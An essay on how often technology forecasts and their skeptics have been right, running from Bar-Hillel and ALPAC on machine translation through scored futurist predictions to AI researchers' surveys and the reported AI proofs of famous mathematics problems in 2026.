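In 1990, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, looked like one of the best examples of a doubter proved right. Researchers had been trying since about 1950 to make computers translate between languages, and many of them believed they would soon have a working system. Bar-Hillel worked in the field himself, and thought he had probably been the only person in the world working on it more than half-time in 1952. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960)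 concluded that a computer working alone would never match an average qualified translator, "not only in the near future but altogether".

He rested this on a children's story, set out in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." The argument runs as follows:

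1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and the translator has to choose.
2. Some researchers hoped that a computer could choose by looking at enough of the surrounding words, but that works only for a reader who already understands them.
3. A human reader chooses the playpen because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.
4. A computer would therefore need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary.
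5. Nobody can supply one, because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

The first four steps have held up well. The fifth is much weaker, as Bar-Hillel partly recognized. He granted that one could envisage a machine that worked out such facts for itself, and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed one. That objection shows only that no program proposed by 1960 could do the job, but he made the claim about every "existing or imaginable program". Rutherford and Dreyfus also generalized from the methods of their day to all methods.

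Bar-Hillel's other forecasts were more modest. He expected a computer and a human editor to produce useful translations together, and thought commercial centres for this were nearly within reach. Bar-Hillel (1962) still wrote that machine quality would "never" approach that of qualified translators, but in the same passage he described the field as stuck unless it radically changed its approach.

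The American agencies funding machine translation research then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to review it. ALPAC (1966) found that the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine output corrected by people, while outside human translators charged $33. Correcting the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch. The committee printed four machine versions of one Russian passage, one of which had "meeth" for "mice", and noted that a 1954 demonstration read better because its sentences had been simple or specially selected. It judged that quick success was "very unlikely", saw no pressing need for it, and recommended continuing the research only for the sake of science.

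The committee also printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who disagreed about the long run. He accepted that machine translation was not yet useful without human correction, but he was convinced that full automation would some day be feasible and economical, though he declined to guess when.

In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began training computers on large collections of translated text instead of giving them rules written by linguists. Neural networks became the main approach around 2016. They learn a great deal about toy boxes and playpens from their training text, which in effect gives them the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply. Today's language models easily choose the playpen meaning, and they translate ordinary text between major languages about as well as a professional.

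People can argue about the exact date. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that they had matched human translators on Chinese news, and others then showed that judges who saw whole documents still preferred the human versions. The choice of year hardly matters for scoring the old forecasts:

| Forecast | Kind of doubt | Scored in 1990 | Scored in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts, 1950s: a working system is just around the corner | None | Wrong | Wrong |
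| Bar-Hillel, 1960: full automation at human quality is unattainable | Impossibility | Right so far | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962: the field is stuck without a radical change of approach | Method | Right so far | Right |
| ALPAC, 1966: quick success is very unlikely | Timing | Right | Right |
| Yngve, 1966: full automation will some day be feasible | None | Open | Right |

Bar-Hillel's claim that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable looked sound for half a century. A single success refutes a forecast of "never" and confirms a forecast of "some day", but no amount of waiting settles either one. Waiting does settle a forecast with a date, and ALPAC's came close enough to having one that later progress no longer changes whether it was right.

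ALPAC may owe part of that score to its own influence. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, although in a later history, *Machine Translation*, he says that most funding stopped for about a decade. With more money, researchers might have changed their approach sooner, but the method that finally worked needed far faster computers and huge amounts of translated text in digital form, neither of which existed in the 1960s. Canadian researchers kept going, and their best-known product, from the 1970s, translated weather forecasts. The cuts probably delayed machine translation by some years, but not by fifty.

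The same caution applies to technologies that have so far failed. Later progress can't vindicate cold fusion as announced in 1989 or the Theranos blood tests, because the claim was that somebody had already succeeded. Hyperloop and the air taxi could still succeed, and the air taxi is likelier to, perhaps as soon as a regulator in Hefei gives approval. If it does, skeptics who said it would never succeed will join the lists of mistaken skeptics, but those who said only that it wouldn't succeed by 2024 will still have been right.

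### Why few people remember correct doubts

Skeptics who were wrong are easier to remember than those who were right, because the technologies they doubted are still in use. Air travel reminds people that Lord Kelvin was wrong to doubt aeroplanes. Nuclear-powered aeroplanes never entered service, and the most visible remains of that programme are two reactors outside a museum in the Idaho desert.

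Correct doubts also make dull quotations. Readers enjoy Newcomb on flight because they know better than a famous astronomer, but they simply agree with Kennedy's message to Congress. When a failure is spectacular enough to remember, people remember promoters such as Elizabeth Holmes far more than doubters such as Eleftherios Diamandis.

The most successful doubts may leave no record, because an engineer who talks a company out of a bad idea prevents the failure that would have proved the engineer right. People mostly remember failures that cost a billion dollars or had celebrity backers. Those failures are as selective a sample as the embarrassing quotations from skeptics who were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often doubters are right.

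ALPAC is an exception, because its doubts about machine translation stayed famous for decades and researchers in the field resented them. Hutchins recalls that interest in machine translation became "something to keep quiet about". In 1996 he complained that many people still repeated the technology's failure as an indisputable fact. By then, companies and governments had been using translation programs for years.

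## How often do old technology forecasts come true?

Scoring every forecast on a list written in advance is a fairer test than hand-picking successes or failures. The share of forecasts that failed is how often someone who doubted all of them was right. For example, if a book listed 100 innovations for the year 2000 and 45 arrived in time, a reader who doubted them all would have been right 55 times, compared with 45 for a reader who believed them all.

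This score measures whether doubts about timing were right, since an innovation that arrives late, in 2010, still counts as a failure. The lists also leave out ideas that experts rejected, so they give a base rate for ideas that somebody backed but can't be used to judge how well experts tell successes from failures.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

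Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were accurate, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field, including aerospace, defence, health and materials. The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. A skeptic who doubted every forecast would have been wrong about most of the computing ones but right about at least half of those in any other field.

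Albright's explanation is that computing equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

Kahn and Wiener were much too sure of themselves, though it takes some work to establish how sure they were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out what they meant from a shorter list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations:

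1. Kahn and Wiener called the 25 even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five".
2. Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so their odds ran from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1.
3. Those odds are probabilities of about 17 to 83 per cent.
4. They thought the 100 innovations likelier than the 25, so they must have given each of the 100 more than 83 per cent.

At that confidence, the forecasters should have expected fewer than 17 of the 100 forecasts to fail, but about 55 did. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people do better on general-knowledge questions. When they say they are 90 per cent sure of a fairly hard answer, they are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

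A confident doubter would also have scored badly. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With 45 forecasts in 100 coming true, the average scores are:

- an enthusiast who gave every innovation 90 per cent: 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45
- a doubter who gave every innovation 10 per cent: 0.45 × 0.9² + 0.55 × 0.1² = 0.37
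- someone who gave every innovation 45 per cent: 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.25

The doubter beats the enthusiast, but someone who simply said "about even" beats them both comfortably.

### Larger collections

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped forecasters slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Experts may have taken on harder questions than non-experts, which would hide some of their skill.

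Wise also comes closest to directly measuring how accurate doubters were. People who predicted that things would stay as they were did about as well as people who predicted change, so the record for those fifty years gives no reason to trust either group more than the other.

The largest count is in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Mullins's team took forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 reports. They found 761 clear enough to assess, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 was a success if the event happened between 1991 and 2009.

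About 35 per cent of the 435 forecasts succeeded, including 37 per cent of those about technology and 18 per cent of those about the economy. The team could check 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 of them (37.5 per cent) succeeded. This rate is a little below the figure from Albright's judges, who used a different rule and a different selection of forecasts from the book.

Among the methods for which the team could check more than ten forecasts, extending a measured trend did best, with 48 per cent of forecasts coming true, which supports Albright's explanation. Panels of experts did worst, with 16 per cent, but that figure is weak evidence against asking experts in general because it comes from a single study, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who wrote the study, drew on more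 than 100 experts in fields such as space exploration and weapons.

Two of Mullins's other findings are less favorable to forecasters than they look. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year ones, at 36 and 34 per cent, but they were scored more leniently. A thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years in either direction, and a ten-year forecast by only three. Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early, but this comparison includes only events that have happened. It leaves out, for example, anything forecast to arrive by 2000 that still hasn't, and those forecasts were certainly too early.

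### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he wanted to test people who had thought hard about technology but weren't famous for having guessed right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked it up, and found that it meant Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

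Karnofsky hired a firm, Arb Research, which searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and none of their fiction, for predictions and paid contractors to score them. He counted only predictions for thirty or more years ahead. Most of these had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions about what technology would be able to do.

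| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous group | Share right, counting that group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |
| All three | 110 | 106 | 43 | 51% | 42% |

All three writers did worse when Arb added their predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture. Asimov's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 44. Wise had earlier found that Americans also predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself.

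One of Asimov's successes was his 1964 forecast that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and a manned expedition would be in planning. That same year, he wrongly forecast that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke held that eminent scientists are "very probably wrong" when they call something impossible. In 1949, he wrote that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by about 1983.

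Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people believed at the time, and Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 hardest predictions right. Some of his correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would travel through time. Karnofsky thought one could fairly call the group "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

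### Professional futurists

The software engineer Dan Luu (2022) found much lower success rates. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 right out of 59, or 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent in *Futurewise* (1998). Most of the others' predictions were too vague or too far ahead for Luu to score comparably.

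Many of these futurists extended trends, as Albright recommends, so extending a trend is not enough to make a forecast reliable. Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the true rate at the time at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil had rounded the rate up and then assumed it would increase.

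Luu thinks that successful forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes. His example is Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions about software in 2004 and got about half of them right. This seems to contradict Wise, who found that expertise in the subject didn't help. But Yegge mostly predicted only five to ten years ahead, and Luu admits that he chose his successful forecasters from memory, which could have biased the sample. Wise's evidence is better on this point because he didn't select people for having been right.

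### Why one count gives half and the other 7 per cent

Karnofsky's and Luu's results differ partly because they assessed different forecasters. Kurzweil and Kaku were selling bold visions of the near future, while Asimov and Clarke were mostly speculating in passing. Luu accepts that Karnofsky's three writers would still score significantly higher than Luu's futurists even if the writers' near misses counted as misses.

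Vague wording accounts for more of the difference. Arb reported that almost none of the writers' predictions said a given technology would pass a given mark by a given year, but it scored them anyway. One that it marked "unambiguously right" said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu refuses to grade such a sentence, because a claim that something may happen can't turn out false. Another was a string of questions about whether computer predictions would spoil professional sport. Including such items raises the score.

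The remaining difference is how strictly forecasts are graded, and Kurzweil's record shows how much this can matter. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded an organisation with Kurzweil, credited him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent.

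In a third assessment of Kurzweil, volunteers scored his 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019. They judged about as many of the 2009 predictions true or nearly true as false or nearly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one, and 52 per cent of the votes were for plain "false". Karnofsky described this record as between "mediocre" and "fine".

Luu objects that the volunteers chose which predictions to judge, so adding up their votes means little. He averaged the votes on each prediction instead and found that only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". He is right about the votes, but his averages are weak evidence too. Only 32 predictions came out as "false", or 30 per cent instead of 52. The other 70 landed in the middle of the scale, and averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle. The result suggests that volunteers found most of Kurzweil's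 forecasts partly true or hard to judge, not that 97 per cent failed.

Asimov's forecasts raise the same difficulty. He wrote that telephone callers in 2014 would see each other on a screen that could also show documents and passages from books. Gizmodo commented that readers who admire Asimov will probably find this forecast more accurate than readers who don't. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used a language model to score predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model's scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had picked out, and were generally harsher.

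Luu accuses Karnofsky of always rounding in favour of the conclusion he wanted. Karnofsky argues in his defence that old forecasters can be overconfident and still worth hearing if a fair share of their surprising predictions come true. Both can be right, because they are measuring different things. Luu's strict marking is the right way to settle a dispute over dates, such as when a futurist predicts a machine by 2019 and a sceptic doubts it. But it is too harsh as a test of whether the futurist had noticed something real, because it treats a machine that arrives in 2024 the same as one that never comes.

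### Forecasters who mark their own work

In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) graded 107 forecasts from a book he had helped write in 1997. The forecasts were for 2025, so he was grading them sixteen years early. One forecast was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this wouldn't happen if present trends continued, but he marked it "on track" because people were becoming more aware of limits.

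*In 1994, the World Future Society Predicted Life in 2025* (Washingtonian, 2025) checked a 1994 report by Joseph Coates, the book's lead author, that made many of the same forecasts as the book. It found that his forecasts were best on technology and poor on housing, health care and politics. Hines had also marked "on track" the forecast that factory-made homes would become the norm in rich countries, but the magazine listed it as a miss. Hines was too severe on at least one forecast. He thought that the forecast of machines whose learning would match or surpass people's needed "a boost", but the magazine counted it as a success.

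Hines reported that he, his colleagues and the editor of *The Futurist* had all been about 67 per cent accurate in their forecasts. He was puzzled by Albright's much lower figure for Kahn and Wiener, so he went through the same 100 forecasts and tried to score them strictly. He judged that 49 had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 had come close. Counting the close ones would have given 74 per cent.

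### Why the scores teach less than they seem to

Muehlhauser had hoped that exercises like these would show how far to trust long-range forecasts, but he concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it is hard to learn much from the exercises.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. The RAND panel forecast in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they would be. It also expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The American army had already introduced one, the bazooka, in 1942, so Mullins's team suspected it was misreading the forecast. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but the team's two sources disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

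Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to stating their confidence, but Muehlhauser still had to infer it from the next list in their book.

The most serious gap is that nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A 1967 poll of informed people about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would have provided a baseline, but none exists. Mullins reported that the forecasts did better than random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing because it is unclear what a random guess about "reliable weather forecasts" would be.

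He also complained that hardly anybody planned to check these forecasts, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, and that studies comparing methods can't show that the method caused the difference. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. But his questions were about topics such as elections and economic growth, and most of the results available in 2019 were for forecasts of five years ahead or less.

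In 1998, Gallup asked Americans what would happen by 2025 (Evans and Saad, *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results*). Most expected cures for cancer (59 per cent) and AIDS (60 per cent), routine lives of 100 years (61 per cent), online shopping in place of ordinary shops (56 per cent) and widespread remote work (52 per cent). Of these five, only widespread remote work has happened. Most people also doubted that ordinary Americans would travel in space or that public transport would largely replace cars, and they were right about both. Seven questions are too few to establish a base rate, but the public was not too timid about technology on these questions.

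### Whether and when

In an older online post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impression after tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention. He thought educated opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become technically feasible. He thought futurists judge feasibility far better, provided they don't contradict known physics, but tend to expect things too soon. He also thought they were poor at predicting social consequences and which working inventions people would buy.

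He called this an impression and said a systematic survey would be useful but expensive. His method of judging undecided cases also favours the futurists. Where nobody yet knew whether a technology was feasible, he judged by which way informed opinion had been moving, and opinion can move towards an idea that later fails.

The scored lists support some of what he says. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all did better on what technology could do than on its wider effects, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 mostly hadn't come true by then. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that forecasters are generally too optimistic, but lists wireless telephones and computers as technologies that surprised even some of their developers. The claim about educated opinion has much less support. Wise found that people who predicted no change did as well as people who predicted change, and the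 Gallup majority expected too much of medicine.

Fewer than half of Wise's predictions from 1890 to 1940 came true, about the same share as Kahn and Wiener's. These counts don't show the gap described by a commenter on the post, who drew on Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* to argue that predictions from around 1900 came true far more often than those from 1950 to 1970.

### The base rates

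| Forecasts | Scored by | Number scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967, computing and communication | Albright's judges | Part of the 100 | About 80% |
| Kahn and Wiener, all fields | Albright's judges | 100 | About 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, technology | Arb Research | 259 | 42–51% |
| Americans, 1890–1940 | Wise | Not given | Under 50% |
| Technology forecasts from 12 reports | Mullins | 128 | 37% |
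| Economic forecasts from 8 reports | Mullins | 91 | 18% |
| RAND's expert panel, 1964 | Mullins | 61 | 16% |
| Dixon, Kurzweil and Kaku | Luu | 59 for Kurzweil | 10%, 7% and 3% |

A sensible starting estimate is that an ordinary technology forecast looking ten or more years ahead has a 35 to 50 per cent chance of coming true roughly on time, so someone who doubts every such forecast can expect to be right between half and two thirds of the time. The estimate should be nearer 5 or 10 per cent when a professional futurist predicts something sweeping by a stated date, and Luu's strict marking is the right test of such a prediction. It can be as high as 80 per cent when a long, steady trend in cost and performance already points to the result, though that figure comes from one list in one field. Scores of 67 per cent or more that forecasters give themselves or their friends are not usable as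 base rates.

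## Have people who doubted AI been wrong more often than other doubters?

About 80 per cent of the computing forecasts in *The Year 2000* came true, so people who doubted them were mostly wrong. Within computing, the early doubters of artificial intelligence have a better record. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Herbert Simon had predicted, and Hubert Dreyfus was right that the programs of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence.

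Better evidence begins in 2016, when researchers started asking large groups for dates and probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 of them, about one in five, replied. She asked when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. The blogger Scott Alexander scored the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six milestones that came before the median date and six that came after it or were overdue, though his table seems to contain eight late ones. The researchers' date for the school essay, 2023, was right.

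Grace asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, and 740 researchers answered. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. This is limited evidence that the forecasts were too cautious, because the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could yet have been late.

The researchers' overconfidence is harder to excuse. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving as early as they did. A well-calibrated group would have expected about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some milestones had happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

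Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than by working out a date. The typical milestone's date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. Someone who always says "about six years" will look accurate if asked six years before the milestone and wrong if asked later. The answers also depended on wording. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, it was 2138.

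Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

Their forecasts for mathematics were still far too late. More than 1,000 researchers answered another survey in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. That error is nearly as large as Simon's in the other direction.

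### Forecasters who knew they would be scored

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and nobody paid them for accuracy. Several tournaments have used people who were better prepared.

Ajeya Cotra, who makes grants for AI research, described a case on the blog Planned Obsolescence in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how AI would score a year later on two benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems used to compare systems. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the best score at the time was 44 per cent. The superforecasters predicted 57, and it reached 68. On MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics contests, the best score was about 7 per cent. They predicted 13 and thought anything above 20 extremely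 unlikely, and it reached 50.

Extending the trend would still have led the superforecasters to underestimate progress on MATH. The paper that introduced the benchmark reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and warned that better algorithms might be necessary. A forecaster in 1965 who extended the trend in computer chess would have made the same mistake. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than the superforecasters', but he learned from the error, and when he forecast both scores again in 2022, the results fell near the middle of his range.

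The forecasting site Metaculus ran a larger tournament, with prize money, on questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested the forecasts for bias in three steps:

1. Each forecast spread its probability over a range of possible results, so the actual result fell at some percentile of that range.
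2. If forecasters are unbiased, results fall evenly across the percentiles, as often below the 20th as above the 80th.
3. If they underestimate progress, too many results fall at the high end.

Across all the questions, the forecasters had no bias, because they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI, since most machines on the list of top supercomputers run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

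The Forecasting Research Institute made the most useful comparison because it asked the same people about AI and other technologies. In 2022 it gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. The percentages below are the chances each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

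| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives odds of about one in 32,000, but this greatly overstates the surprise because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. Someone who was wrong about that would be wrong about all four.

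The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Someone who thought these forecasters were too optimistic would have been right about climate technology but badly wrong about AI. Two technologies are a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence that doubts about AI have recently done worse than doubts about something else.

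### The mathematics of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Institute began surveying every month in 2025. Between August and September, it asked them about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

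Many of the pessimists started from a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which implies a chance of about 9 per cent (2.3 ÷ 25) of solving another in the 28 months to the end of 2027. The median expert's forecast of 10 per cent was therefore about what the problems' history alone would suggest, without any knowledge of AI. Others thought that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that language models could only apply known techniques. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

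On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents found a case in which the equations "blow up". The proof was checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Three months earlier, Howlett (2026) had reported new results that challenged AI's promise on these equations in *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*.

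The 10 per cent forecast deserves some defence. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and some of the experts thought this ruled out the early dates whatever AI achieved. As with Fermi's 10 per cent for a chain reaction, one event can't show that the figure was badly calibrated. But other forecasters did better. In late 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem at 38 per cent (isinlor 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*). In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half". A rival company was the first to do so, twenty months later.

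On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day.

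A proof can fail to bring the understanding people had hoped for. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that mathematicians said they were not learning much from OpenAI's solution. Deep Blue had disappointed chess enthusiasts in the same way, by winning without revealing how people think. But the forecasters had been asked whether AI would solve a problem, and those who thought that would require a different kind of machine were wrong.

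### P versus NP

The next dispute is about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all experts think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. In late November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of computing, wrote on his blog on 25 November that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The following month, Lance Fortnow, another leading theorist, took a less hopeful view in a blog post called *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. He also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good approach to proving it and repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

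Anyone arguing from past skeptics' mistakes would now side with Aaronson. That argument has some force, because people had also doubted quick solutions to other famous problems on the grounds that nobody could see an approach. But most of the people who were wrong in 2025 doubted AI's abilities, whereas Fortnow mainly doubts that the problem is ready to be solved by anyone. Their mistakes are weaker evidence against his view.

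The list of AI's successes is also subject to a selection effect, because companies have good reason to announce the problems their systems solve and little reason to announce those they gave up on. The problems that remain open are probably harder on average than those already solved.

Neither man gave a year or a probability. Aaronson could still defend "not far" after a long wait, and Fortnow's forecast could be proved wrong at any moment but can't be confirmed while he is alive. If each stated the probability of a proof by 2030, readers could begin to score their forecasts.

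### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

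Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad even if he meant only image analysis. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so software could beat them at reading images without replacing them. Anyone who followed the advice would now be short of specialists who take about a decade to train.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his forecast as missed, along with three about 2025. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 per cent of code. Of the five forecasts settled so far, only the one that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad came true. The site aims to track the loudest predictions, so these are not a fair sample of what enthusiasts believed.

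Jessica Taylor makes the same reservation about the forecasts she collected in *2025 in AI predictions*. She found that most of the forecasts for that year overestimated AI, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. One writer expected the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was a year too early.

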